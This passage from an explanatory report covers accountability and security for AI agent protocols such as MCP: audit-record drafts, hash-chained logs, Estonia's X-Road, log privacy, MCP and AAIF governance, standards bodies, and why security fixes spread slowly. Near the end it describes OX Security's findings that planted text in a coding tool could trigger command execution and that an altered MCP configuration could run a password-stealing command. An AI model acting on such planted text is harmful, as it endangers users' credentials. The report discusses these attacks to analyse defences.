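  "delegation_chain": ["customer-4821", "assistant-42"],
  "authorization": { "scope": ["payments:write"] } }
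```

The `parent_id` points to the interaction record containing the user's instruction. The bank would write its own record from the request it received, regardless of what the assistant reported. The example has no fields for the model version, the arguments or the result, but Kühlewind and Birkholz describe its field names as placeholders. They also say that ordinary trace identifiers could be a basis for linking the records, once extended to include identity, delegation and authorization.

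*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies the contents of a single record in more detail. Each record must include the agent's version, the type of action, its outcome and whether the recorder wrote the record before or after the action. The model's identifier is optional. High-risk systems must write one record before any payment and a second with the outcome. If the connection breaks between the two, an investigator who finds only the first record knows that the money may have moved.

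Other drafts have a narrower scope. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a format for recording an agent's conversations. Emirdag (2026) wants independent parties to hold the evidence, because a company that controls its own audit log can alter it. Hood (2026) proposes a log of when agents are created, changed and revoked. *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) describes a package of records for regulators to inspect.

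All six are individual drafts submitted to the IETF. Anyone can submit one, the IETF does not endorse it, and it lapses after six months unless someone renews it. Formal standards bodies are working on AI logging more generally. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC's international standard, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, and CEN-CENELEC's European standard, *prEN 18229-1*, had each reached a new stage. Both are relevant to the record-keeping duty in the EU's AI Act.

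| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | Overall design for agent audits | Draft of September 2026, expires 11 March 2027 |
| Sharif | Format of a single record | Draft of August 2026, expires 19 February 2027 |
| Birkholz and colleagues | Agent conversations | Draft of February 2026, revised in August |
| Emirdag | Independently held evidence | Draft of April 2026, expiry date 15 October 2026 |
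| Sato | Records for regulators | Draft of May 2026, expiry date 24 November 2026 |
| Hood | Agent identity events | Draft of May 2026, expiry date 27 November 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | AI system logging | Final draft by June 2026 |
| CEN-CENELEC prEN 18229-1 | AI system logging | Enquiry stage from May 2026, publication planned for May 2027 |

Companies therefore have no settled standard for agent audit records to comply with. The drafts also need careful reading. For example, Sharif's draft describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on the life cycle of AI systems, although the standard's title is about logging.

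### How a hash chain exposes a changed entry

Whoever stores a log can usually edit it, but a hash chain makes edits detectable. Each entry contains a hash, or short fingerprint, of the entry before it, so changing one entry breaks its link to the next.

Real systems use long hashes, but a toy version is enough to show the method. To get an entry's hash, add the number in the entry to the previous hash, multiply by 37 and keep the last three digits. The assistant's log of the plumber episode has three entries:

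| Entry | Content | Hash of the entry before | Calculation | Entry's own hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search finds 2 messages | 000 | (0 + 2) × 37 = 74 | 074 |
| 2 | Payment of 480 euros | 074 | (74 + 480) × 37 = 20,498 | 498 |
| 3 | Payment of 495 euros | 498 | (498 + 495) × 37 = 36,741 | 741 |

Suppose the assistant's maker later changes 480 to 48 to make the mistake look smaller. The second entry's hash is now

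(74 + 48) × 37 = 4,514, which gives 514,

but the third entry still contains 498. Anyone who checks the chain will find the mismatch.

The maker could also replace 498 with 514 in the third entry. The third entry's own hash would then change from 741 to 333. In a longer log, the maker would have to recalculate the hash of every later entry, which a computer can do in moments. The chain therefore gives little protection against the log's owner unless someone else has a copy of a recent hash. If the maker had sent 741 to the bank on the evening of the payments, the maker could not pass off the new version as the original.

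Deleting the third entry would be even easier, because the first two would still match. Sharif recommends a closing entry with the number of records and a hash of the whole session. This entry also needs an outside copy, because the maker could otherwise replace it. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest registering important records with a transparency log, an add-only list that others can check. The log issues a receipt, so the maker cannot later deny that the record existed.

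The toy hash is too weak for real use, because a payment of 1,480 euros would give the second entry the same hash as one of 480. Sharif specifies SHA-256, which produces 64 characters and makes it practically impossible to find two entries with the same hash.

Hashes cannot reveal an action that nobody recorded. If the assistant made a third payment of 200 euros without writing an entry, or recorded an approval that the user never gave, its chain would still be intact. Sharif therefore prefers to have a separate component, such as a gateway, write the entries, although a gateway can only record the traffic that passes through it.

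The best way to check an agent's log is to compare it with a log kept by the service the agent used. If a bank recorded three payments and the agent recorded two, one of the logs is wrong. Kühlewind and Birkholz rely on this kind of comparison, and they acknowledge that it fails if the service refuses to record what happened or if all the operators collude.

### Estonia's X-Road

Estonia has used paired, signed records nationwide for years. It launched X-Road in 2001 so that public bodies and companies could exchange data without copying it all into one central database.

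Each organisation on X-Road runs a security server at the edge of its network. When a clinic needs a patient's address, its server signs the request and sends it through an encrypted connection to the population register's server. That server checks whether the register has given the clinic access to this service, then returns a signed answer. Both servers log the signed messages and get time stamps for them from a trusted outside service. If the two organisations later disagree about a request, each has the other's signed message as evidence. X-Road's central service distributes the list of members but does not handle the data they exchange.

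Through the Data Tracker, a tool on the state's web portal, Estonians can see some of the records of which institutions have looked up their data and when. Logs of this kind have exposed misuse, and Estonia's Data Protection Inspectorate has repeatedly brought cases against police officers and health workers who looked people up without a work reason. Their access was technically valid, so an automatic permissions check would have allowed the queries. Detecting the misuse took someone who knew there was no good reason for the query.

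The Data Tracker covers only the databases whose owners have joined it, and the authorities can withhold entries that would warn a suspect about an investigation. X-Road authenticates organisations, not individual employees. The requesting organisation's own system fills in the employee's identity, much as an MCP client reports its own name. A nurse who opens a file inside the hospital's own system sends no X-Road request, so the hospital needs a separate log of such access. X-Road also cannot show who copied the data after it arrived.

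Such a system is also hard to reproduce with MCP. Estonian law makes X-Road the normal route to state databases, and every organisation must register before connecting. By contrast, anyone can publish an MCP server, and no central body can require its operator to sign or keep anything.

### When the log becomes a surveillance resource

A complete log of what a personal assistant did would list its owner's searches, payments, medical appointments and messages in chronological order. It would come close to the single file that members of the US Congress feared in the 1960s. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that audit records are "intrinsically rich" in information about users. Even without content, a trace that crosses company boundaries can reveal how large a task was and which agents took part. They add that companies already use trace data from ordinary software to profile accounts, and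 that attackers use it for reconnaissance.

Courts can demand such logs for reasons unrelated to the people in them. In May 2025, a US judge hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had erased. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September, but the court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who were not parties to the case.

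Logs can also help the people they describe. In 2023, in a case about a Finnish bank, the EU's highest court ruled that customers may learn when and why staff consulted their data, though normally not which employees did so. The bank could answer such a question only because it had kept a log.

#### Dividing and reducing the log

Letting each party keep its own records, as X-Road does, can reduce the danger. The bank would hold records of payments and the mail provider records of searches, and an investigator would combine them only for a specific dispute. This helps less with personal assistants, because the host application already handles all the data. It also conflicts with using an independent recorder, which makes the evidence stronger but gives another organisation a copy of sensitive records.

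A second way is to store less. Sharif's draft bans raw inputs and outputs from the audit log and replaces them with hashes. An investigator who has the original invoice can hash it to confirm that the assistant used that version, but someone who steals only the log cannot read the invoice.

Hashes protect short or predictable values poorly. If a log contains only the hash of a payment amount, an ordinary computer can hash all one million possible amounts up to 10,000 euros, counted in cents, in about a second and find the match. Combining the amount with a long random number before hashing prevents this, provided the company stores that number outside the log. A hash is also useless for explaining a mistake without the original content, so some party has to keep that content for as long as a dispute is likely.

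Encryption allows this with less exposure, because the log's operator can encrypt the content so that only a chosen auditor can read it. The time of each call and the parties to it may still be visible, and an entry showing a call to a cancer clinic is revealing even if its content is encrypted. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore also suggest using a different identifier for the user with each service or, when a request leaves a company, replacing the chain of earlier agents with a code that only that company can translate.

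#### Deleting records and watching the auditors

Keeping logs for less time limits how much a thief or a court can obtain. Sharif recommends keeping them for at least 12 months for high-risk AI systems and six for others. A person whose assistant makes 200 tool calls a day would have about 36,000 log entries after six months and 73,000 after a year.

Deletion conflicts with the hash chain, because removing an entry looks like tampering. Sharif proposes replacing the entry with a "tombstone" that keeps the original hash and records the reason for the deletion. Software that checks the chain then accepts the gap. But an operator could remove an embarrassing entry the same way and label the deletion a privacy request. To prevent that, someone other than the operator, such as the person who requested the deletion, would have to confirm each one.

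Finally, the operator can record every time someone opens the log, whether an employee, auditor or police officer. Each entry would state who opened it and why, and would ideally be stored where that person could not edit it. Users could see these entries, as Estonians see some queries in the Data Tracker. This deters curious employees, who could lose their jobs. It does little to stop a thief who copies the storage directly, or to inform users when a court forbids the company to tell them.

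The risk also depends on which actions a company chooses to audit in full. A payment, a deletion or the release of a medical record justifies a signed entry that is kept for a year. When an agent reads a public weather forecast, a diagnostic message that is deleted after a week is probably enough. It is harder to decide how fully to log searches of private data, because they don't change any records but are what the police officers and health workers in Estonia misused.

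## Who writes the standards and who can change them

MCP recommends that clients log tool use and that a person be able to refuse a tool call, but it requires neither. Making either one compulsory would mean changing "SHOULD" to "MUST" in the specification. Eight people, all employed by large companies, decide on such changes. Other bodies, including the US government's standards agency and the International Telecommunication Union, are also working on rules for agents, but most of that work is still voluntary, unfinished or both.

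### How a change enters MCP

In July 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced a formal procedure for changes to the project, inspired by those of the programming languages Python and Rust. Anyone can write a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), which describes a change and the reasons for it. Small corrections don't need one, but new features, incompatible changes and controversial choices do.

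Suppose an engineer at a bank proposes that Model Context Protocol (MCP) clients MUST record every call to a tool that moves money. Under MCP's *SEP Guidelines*, the engineer first needs a sponsor, normally the working group that covers the subject. A proposal outside the project's roadmap priorities faces "a longer queue and a higher bar". The core maintainers, who steer the specification, can also sponsor proposals but usually sponsor only their own. One of them, Kurtis Van Gent, wrote the proposal that retired MCP's Logging feature.

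The engineer also has to supply a prototype that reviewers can run. The sponsor then puts the proposal on the agenda of the core maintainers, who meet every two weeks. They look for a working prototype, a clear benefit, community support and a fit with the roadmap and design principles.

If they accept the proposal, the engineer writes the specification text and completes an example implementation. Someone also has to write a conformance test, an automated check that a program follows the new rule. Every MUST and SHOULD needs a test or a documented reason for not having one. The sponsor then marks the proposal as final, and the text joins the draft of the next revision. The official software kits do not have to support a change before it becomes final, so a rule can enter the specification before most developers' tools support it.

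| Stage | Who can stop the proposal | What the author can do |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking a sponsor | The working group, or its lead if the proposal does not fit the roadmap | Appeal a lead's decision to the core maintainers |
| 180 days without a sponsor | The core maintainers close it as "dormant" | Find a sponsor and reopen it |
| Formal review | The core maintainers reject it or return it with comments | Revise it, or write a competing proposal |
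| After acceptance | The sponsor, until the text, implementation and tests are complete | Supply what is missing |
| After any of these decisions | The lead maintainers, by veto | The rules provide no appeal |

The Model Context Protocol's template for group charters gives working group leads the power to close proposals and requires them to record their reasons.

#### The lead maintainers

The Model Context Protocol's two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, belong to the group of core maintainers and can overrule it. They also appoint and remove the group's six other members. The protocol's governance page compares their role to a "Benevolent Dictator for Life", a common open-source term for a founder who has the last word.

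The Model Context Protocol rules for contributors describe the lead maintainer role as "held for life". The project can replace a lead maintainer who is unable to serve, and it can revoke any role for misconduct or long absence, but contributors cannot vote a lead maintainer out over an unpopular decision. Under the same rules, lead maintainers should intervene only when a governance decision is contested or the core maintainers cannot agree. The people in the role have changed once. The original Model Context Protocol governance proposal named Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, and Spahr-Summers has since stepped back to emeritus status.

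Only the two lead maintainers can propose amendments to the governance rules. An amendment also needs the votes of two thirds of the core maintainers and the approval of LF Projects, a Linux Foundation company. If the lead maintainers count as core maintainers, that means six votes out of eight. Bucknall and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the lead maintainers' control when they conclude that any decision to make the project more accountable rests with those two people. But the other six core maintainers are a weak check on the lead maintainers, who can remove them.

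Seats in the MCP project belong to individuals, and none are reserved for companies. But Bucknall and colleagues found in October 2026 that everyone in its leadership worked for one of eight companies. All eight are also top-tier members of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which houses the protocol.

### Who controls the Agentic AI Foundation

The AAIF's governing board controls the foundation's budget, oversees its publicity and reviews projects that want to join. The board cannot vote on MCP proposals, and MCP's lead maintainers kept their authority when Anthropic donated the project to the foundation. The board matters more for the foundation's other projects, which have included A2A since August 2026, and for who can join them.

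Companies buy membership in tiers, and higher fees bring more influence. The foundation's charter limits the platinum tier to eight members, and the same eight have filled it since the foundation opened: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Bucknall and colleagues compared the foundation's board with the boards of two other Linux Foundation funds, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which houses software for running large online services, and the PyTorch Foundation, which houses a widely used library for building AI models.

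| Membership tier | AAIF board | CNCF board | PyTorch board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | 1 seat each, at most 8 members | 1 seat each | 1 seat each |
| Gold | 1 seat for the whole tier | 1 seat per 5 members, up to 3 | 1 seat per 3 members |
| Silver | None | 1 seat per 10 members, up to 3 | 1 seat per 10 members, up to 3 |
| Others | None | The chairs of two technical bodies and 2 elected developers | 1 associate member and 1 member of the technical council |

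Platinum members therefore hold eight of the AAIF's nine board seats, or 89%. Under the CNCF's formula, the other groups could hold up to 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 seats, so eight platinum members would have 8 of 18, or 44%. But the CNCF doesn't cap platinum members, so large companies would have a majority there too if there were more than ten. The AAIF's cap keeps other large companies out of its top tier, but smaller members and developers have so little say because they lack the seats that the CNCF's formula could give them.

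The AAIF's technical committee is narrower still, with one seat for each platinum member and no others. Its chair is an MCP lead maintainer and its co-chair is a core maintainer. The CNCF's equivalent has eleven members. The governing board elects six, companies that use the software but do not sell it elect two, project maintainers elect one, and those already on the committee choose the last two.

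For the AAIF's first three years, any platinum member that contributed a project can veto an amendment to the charter, a new policy, a higher platinum cap or the admission of another project. Bucknall and colleagues identify these members as Anthropic, Block and OpenAI. The period would end in December 2028 if it counts from the AAIF's launch. Bucknall and colleagues found no such veto period in the charters of other Linux Foundation funds. They also note that the CNCF's charter commits it to neutrality and rejects "pay-to-play" decisions, whereas the AAIF's charter has no section on values.

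The governance rules of PyTorch and Kubernetes are possible alternatives to MCP's. Like MCP, PyTorch has a lead maintainer with the final say, but a supermajority of its core maintainers can remove that person. Active contributors to Kubernetes, the CNCF's best-known project, elect its seven-member steering committee for two-year terms.

### How the IETF fills its leadership

The IETF has no members, and anyone can join a working group's discussions. The groups decide by "rough consensus". People at a meeting sometimes hum to show support, and a chair judges whether the group agrees and has dealt with the objections. A steering group gives final approval to each standard.

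Each year, the IETF randomly selects ten contributors to form a nominating committee, which appoints most of its leaders, usually for two years. Attending three of the last five meetings is one way to become eligible for the draw. If 20 eligible people sign a petition to remove a leader, a second randomly selected committee considers it and can remove the leader by a three-quarters majority. A company can employ many of the people in the draw, but IETF rules allow at most two of the ten nominating committee members to have the same employer.

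Critics say that large companies dominate the IETF. Five companies with two seats each could fill a nominating committee. Companies also pay engineers, who formally take part as individuals, to work on standards full time. Few volunteers or charities can spare that much time. According to research that Bucknall and colleagues cite, the most influential 10% of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of draft standards from 2010 to 2019. Other critics say confrontational discussions keep non-profit organisations away.

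Authorship figures are weak evidence of corporate control, because a few people do much of the work in most volunteer projects. But the criticism weakens any claim that open participation by itself gives the public a voice. Someone whose bank connects to agents through MCP is unlikely to attend IETF meetings either. The IETF and MCP differ more in how leaders can be removed, since IETF contributors have a procedure for dismissing a leader whose decisions they oppose.

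### The case for concentrated control

A small group can act quickly and keep a design consistent. The MCP project limits the number of core maintainers to preserve a "coherent technical vision" as it grows. Without such limits, a protocol might accumulate several incompatible ways of doing the same thing, which would bring back some of the work that MCP was meant to remove.

Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) shows the risk of slow standards procedures. In the 1980s, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the telephone authorities' standards body promoted it as a rival to the internet's protocols, with backing from governments and large computer companies. National delegations negotiated the specifications before working versions existed, and the compromises made the result hard to implement. By the early 1990s, many OSI committees were themselves using the internet's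 protocols to coordinate their work by email.

That history supports requiring prototypes more than it supports having leaders for life. The IETF also insisted on working software, and its standards prevailed without anyone holding a permanent veto. MCP already requires a prototype for each proposal.

Concentrated authority could also improve security. Bucknall and colleagues accept that a small leadership might prioritise protections that a larger group would argue over for years. For example, MCP's maintainers moved to a safer method of client registration within eight months of introducing a risky one. But the same people can refuse a protection just as quickly, and they may do so because it would be expensive for their employers or help a competitor. Bucknall and colleagues raise this possibility but do not claim that anyone has abused the power.

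MCP's specification has an open licence, so dissatisfied developers could copy it and start a rival protocol. They would have to persuade companies that already support MCP to maintain a second standard, and Bucknall and colleagues consider direct competition infeasible at MCP's present size. iTnews' *Nvidia, OpenAI, Microsoft to make AI agents interoperable* reports that the three companies have formed a consortium. This shows that large companies are still willing to cooperate on agents outside existing groups, but the consortium would threaten MCP only if it produced a competing protocol.

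Bucknall and colleagues distinguish three kinds of legitimacy, a division taken from political science. Input legitimacy means that the people affected have a say, throughput legitimacy that the procedure is open and accountable, and output legitimacy that the results serve those people. MCP's public proposals help with the first two, but the lack of a way to dismiss its leaders counts against MCP. Bucknall and colleagues do not judge its output legitimacy. A secure protocol could serve its users well even if they had little say in it, but they would have no recourse if its leaders' priorities changed.

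### What NIST has published

NIST, whose guidelines many companies follow voluntarily, launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three lines of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. It also lists "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" as an aim, so the initiative serves industrial policy as well as safety.

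NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) promises voluntary guidelines to inform standards that industry develops. It does not plan to write a rival to MCP. The National Science Foundation is to invest in the security of open-source protocols.

NIST has so far published proposals and advice on agent identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a concept paper, released as an initial public draft. A later NIST blog post draws on the public comments and argues that many of the problems are decades old, so developers should start from existing identity standards. The blog series continued on 27 October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Blog posts can influence designers, but nobody can test a product for compliance with them.

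NIST has also finished related work outside the initiative's original list. In September, NIST (2026) completed guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse, which organisations can apply to agents' tokens as well as people's. In October, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for handling incidents with highly capable agents. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) advises organisations to monitor agents for unexpected activity, keep evidence, shut down unwanted activity and notify the government. This advice is close to a logging and safety requirement, but it is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that train or test agents.

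NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), from November, announces a finished report on a May meeting of more than 400 people. The report lists evidence collection and the division of responsibilities as subjects for future work. On 9 November, NIST (2026) also released a draft list of attacks on AI agents and defences against them, which is open for comment until 18 December.

These recent documents use "SI" because the US government officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in September, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). The NIST centre that launched the initiative also changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

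### The other standards bodies

Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, finds less direct duplication than one might expect between the IETF and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for web pages and browsers. New groups appear almost every week, but the fact that a group exists is little indication of how far its work has progressed. Anyone can start a W3C community group, but a formal W3C standard needs a chartered working group, evidence that developers can implement it, and a review by W3C members.

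At ISO, each country has one vote through its national standards body. A draft international standard normally needs support from two thirds of the countries taking part in the committee, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint AI committee, SC 42. Bucknall and colleagues describe its work so far as relevant to agents but not specifically about them.

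The table separates finished standards, most of which predate agents or cover AI generally, from work that is still under way.

| Body | Finished standards that agents can use | Work in progress | What gives its standards force |
|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | OAuth and its extensions | Individual drafts on agents' audit records | Developers adopt them; MCP makes some mandatory for its own users |
| W3C | Decentralized identifiers, which the Agent Network Protocol uses | Community group work on that protocol and on WebMCP, which lets web pages offer tools to agents | Makers of browsers and other software adopt them |
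| OpenID Foundation | OpenID Connect, a login standard | Community group work on agent identity | Identity companies adopt them |
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | ISO/IEC 42001, on how organisations manage AI | ISO/IEC 24970 on logging, in final draft by June 2026 | Customers or laws may demand them |
| CEN-CENELEC (European) | AI terminology adopted from ISO/IEC | prEN 18229-1 on logging, planned for May 2027 | Some can help companies show that they comply with EU law |
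| ETSI (European) | EN 304 223, a security baseline for AI systems | Further work on securing AI | Voluntary unless a contract or law refers to them |
| ITU | X.509, the format of the certificates that secure websites use | Standards specifically for AI agents | Voluntary unless national law adopts them |
| China's bodies | A mandatory standard for labelling AI-generated content | Agent standards at a state research academy, CAICT | The state can make a national standard mandatory |

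One of the OpenID Foundation's community groups published a white paper on agents in October 2025, and the OpenID Foundation (2026) sent NIST the group's answers on agent security the following March. The answers describe a gap between what people expect of agent identity and what developers have built. Neither document is a specification, so companies cannot yet certify an agent against them, though the foundation could turn this work into a standard.

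Of the standards in the table, China's have the most direct legal force. National standards with the prefix "GB" are mandatory, while those with "GB/T" are recommendations. The labelling standard is a GB standard, so companies in China have had to follow it since it took effect in September 2025. A mandatory standard for agents' logs would apply to every product in that market, but an American company that does not operate there could ignore it.

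Buyers can also give a formal standard force by requiring suppliers to meet it. For example, a hospital might accept bids only from suppliers certified to ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate would show that an auditor had checked how the supplier manages AI, but not that the supplier's agent asks before deleting a patient's appointment.

### Who could add a requirement that most agents would meet

MCP's core maintainers are in the best position to add a rule. They control the specification that most tool developers already use, and they could change it without approval from a government or a national delegation. Covering tasks that one agent delegates to another would require a separate change to A2A. Neither change would cover agents that work through a browser or a company's private connectors.

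New wording alone would not be enough, because developers can deviate from the specification. How well a requirement worked would depend on whether anyone other than the client could detect a violation. Three possible rules for payments illustrate the difference:

| Requirement | Who could detect a client that ignored it |
|---|---|
| The access token must state a maximum amount | The bank's server, which could refuse the payment |
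| A person must confirm each payment | The bank, if the user confirms on its own page; otherwise perhaps nobody |
| The client must keep a record for a year | Nobody, until someone asked to see the record |

The maintainers could make a permission rule effective by requiring servers to reject calls that break it, as they already do for requests whose header and body disagree. The bank's server could also write its own log. A conformance test could check whether a client sends the right fields, but not whether it would still have its records a year later.

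For a rule to spread quickly, the maintainers of MCP's official software kits would need to make the safe behaviour the default. Developers would then get it with an update and have to take an extra step to avoid it. The companies behind the most widely used assistants could go further and block connections to servers that did not comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all have engineers or representatives in the groups that run MCP or its foundation, and these companies could add this check to their own products without waiting for a new specification.

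These companies may have commercial reasons not to add safeguards. A confirmation page makes an assistant slower, a strict rule may break existing servers, and a company that acts alone may lose users to a competitor. A rule that applied to every company would remove that last disadvantage, which is a good reason to put it in the protocol rather than leave it to each company.

NIST could put pressure on suppliers and provide some of the standards' content. The law firm Pillsbury expects practical standards from NIST's initiative to influence procurement requirements and the supervision of financial institutions. If federal agencies bought only assistants that kept specified records, suppliers would have a reason to build record-keeping once and offer it to everyone. NIST would first have to turn its proposals into a precise requirement, and a purchasing rule would still not cover free assistants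 or small developers who sell nothing to the government.

The most promising route is therefore for NIST or another public body to define the requirement, for an MCP working group to sponsor it with a prototype, and for the core maintainers to adopt it together with a test and defaults in the official kits. The lead maintainers could still veto it under the present rules.

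## Why protections are hard to add after adoption

A new requirement in MCP's specification does not change existing servers and assistants. Someone has to update each of them, and owners who update early may gain little until others do the same. The internet's designers faced the same problem when they added security to protocols that millions of computers already used, and some of that work is still unfinished after more than twenty years.

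### Why few want to move first

Suppose a new login method prevents fraud only if both the assistant and the server support it. Adding it costs a server's owner 500 dollars. It would save the owner 2,000 dollars a year if every assistant used it, but only 200 if a tenth of them did (the figures are invented). Over one year, adding it pays off only if the share of assistants that use it is above

500 ÷ 2,000 = 25%.

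The makers of assistants make a similar calculation about servers. If almost no one in either group has switched, neither group has a reason to start, even though everyone would be better off if they all did.

Retiring the old method is also difficult. Suppose 90% of servers have switched, independently of one another, and a user has connected ten. The chance that all ten have switched is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

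If an assistant dropped the old method, 65% of such users would lose at least one connection, so its maker will probably keep supporting both methods. Attackers can then still exploit the old weakness, sometimes by tricking two up-to-date programs into using the old method.

Bucknall and colleagues divide the obstacles into practical and economic ones. Practical obstacles include the cost of the work, the risk of interrupting a service, the need to stay compatible with old versions and the extra computation that cryptography requires. Economic obstacles arise when the work is affordable but the party who would do it gains too little. People also get used to the price of the insecure version and may then refuse to pay more for security, even if they would have paid the higher price had there been no cheaper option.

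### How the web came to be encrypted

The early internet connected mostly academics who trusted one another. In November 1988, a Cornell graduate student released the Morris worm, a self-copying program that disabled more than 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those online. Even after this, Cornell's commission on the incident wrote that scholars should not have to build "walls as high as the sky" to protect their privacy.

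HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, became a published standard in 1996 without encryption, so anyone on the route between a reader and a website could read or alter a page. The browser company Netscape had already developed a way to encrypt connections. The IETF published its own version, TLS, in 1999, and in 2000 it described how to use TLS for web pages, a combination known as HTTPS. Online shops adopted HTTPS because the payment card industry required it, but most other sites did not. In 2017, half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted HTTP by default, and most smaller sites did not support HTTPS at all.

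A site needs a certificate to offer HTTPS, and certificates used to cost money. Studies that Bucknall and colleagues cite found that installing them was too complex even for people with expertise. A site that stayed unencrypted lost very little, because its visitors bore most of the risk. HTTPS was still one of the easier protections to add. Browsers had supported it since the 1990s, so a site could protect its visitors without waiting for any other site.

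Three changes finally made encryption normal. In late 2015, Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service, began issuing free certificates that software could request and renew automatically. The US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. Browser makers began warning people about unencrypted sites, and since July 2018 Chrome has labelled every such page "Not secure".

Free certificates removed most of the cost of switching, and the warnings gave site owners a reason to switch because they might drive visitors away. The federal order directly affected only a small part of the web. None of the three depended on a new kind of cryptography. They came within a few years of each other, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

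### IPv6, DNSSEC and RPKI

Other improvements to the internet have spread more slowly or are still incomplete. The adoption figures are from Bucknall and colleagues in October 2026.

| Protocol | What it adds | Published | Adoption | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPv6 | Many more internet addresses than its predecessor, IPv4 | 1998 | About 50% of internet users | It is not compatible with IPv4, so early adopters have to run both |
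| DNSSEC | Signatures in the directory that translates domain names into addresses | 2005 | Below 10% | Signing a name helps only if others check the signature |
| RPKI | Signed records of which network may announce which addresses | 2012 | About 50% coverage | A record helps only if other networks reject false announcements |

IPv6 is mainly a response to the shortage of addresses, but it shows how much difficulty incompatibility causes. RPKI addresses a weakness that caused a well-known failure in 2008, when Pakistan's main telephone company tried to block YouTube inside the country. The company accidentally announced to the whole internet that it was the route to YouTube, and the site became unreachable for about two hours.

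The percentages measure different things, so they do not show that DNSSEC is five times harder to adopt than RPKI. Bucknall and colleagues also chose cases in which adoption was slow, so they cannot show how often a late protection spreads quickly.

### A replaced login method that still works

MCP's maintainers have already had to keep a weak feature for compatibility. They cannot remove Dynamic Client Registration, the flawed way for unknown programs to register themselves, before July 2027. By then it will have been in the protocol for 28 months, 20 of them after a safer method became available.

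In the meantime, an attacker can use the old method wherever a server still accepts it, however careful the user's own assistant is. A bank can protect its customers immediately by switching off the old method, but that would lock out any assistant that supports no other.

The old method also takes up developers' time. Authorization servers had been rejecting desktop programs because their return addresses were on the user's own machine. The Model Context Protocol release that deprecated the method therefore also included a fix for it, which requires clients to state their application type.

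The twelve-month notice period makes such delays normal. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) reports that there was previously no formal policy, and a breaking change could arrive without warning. Developers can now plan their updates, but a feature with a known weakness will usually stay for at least another year.

MCP can still change in large, incompatible ways. The July revision removed sessions, which forced developers to rewrite code that relied on them. But operators had asked for that change because it made large services cheaper to run. A security measure that adds work and mostly protects other people is less likely to get the same support.

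### The dispute over starting local servers

A second case concerns MCP servers that run on the user's own machine. The assistant starts such a server by running a command from a configuration file, which might contain this:

```
{ "command": "npx",
  "args": ["example-mail-server"] }
```

Here `npx` is a program that downloads a package and runs it. The assistant then exchanges messages with the server through stdio, the standard text channels between programs on one machine. MCP's official software kits do not check whether the command starts an MCP server. An attacker who can change the file could replace the command with one that uploads the user's passwords. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* reports that when no server starts, the command still runs and the user sees only an error.

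In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* described several ways to exploit this. Some web applications let outsiders enter a command through a settings page. In the coding tool Windsurf, planted text could lead to a command running without a click from the user. OX, which sells security software, ran commands on six live services and got a harmless test entry into nine of eleven MCP directories.

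OX estimated that up to 200,000 installations were vulnerable. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* puts the number OX found on the public internet at 7,374. OX's figure of 150 million is for software downloads, and many of those copies may run where no outsider can change the configuration.

#### What each side argued

OX had contacted Anthropic in January, and Anthropic replied that running the command was "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and a secure default. On this view, the user controls the configuration and has chosen to run the program. If an application lets strangers change the configuration, its developer has to check what they enter. The makers of LangChain and of FastMCP, a tool for building MCP servers, gave similar answers.

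The project's security policy adds that a malicious local server can already run any code once someone starts it. Model Context Protocol states that the stdio connection "is not a sandbox". The security company ARMO points out that other developer tools also run commands from configuration files. Jupyter, a program many data scientists use, has done so for about a decade without anyone calling it a critical flaw.

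OX replied that leaving the checks to each developer guarantees that many will get them wrong. Its tests support this, since it found the same weakness in one product after another. But GitHub's installation withstood the tests, which shows that an application can block the attack by itself. The comparison with Jupyter is less reassuring for agents because an agent that reads strangers' text and can edit files may change its own configuration, which is then no longer fully under the user's control.

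#### What the proposed fix would have broken

OX's main proposal was manifest-only execution, in which an application would start only named servers from a fixed list instead of running any command it received, as BD TechTalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* explains. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this would have broken the way every existing stdio server starts. Each server's author would have had to publish a manifest, a file describing how to start the server, and each client would have had to enforce it.

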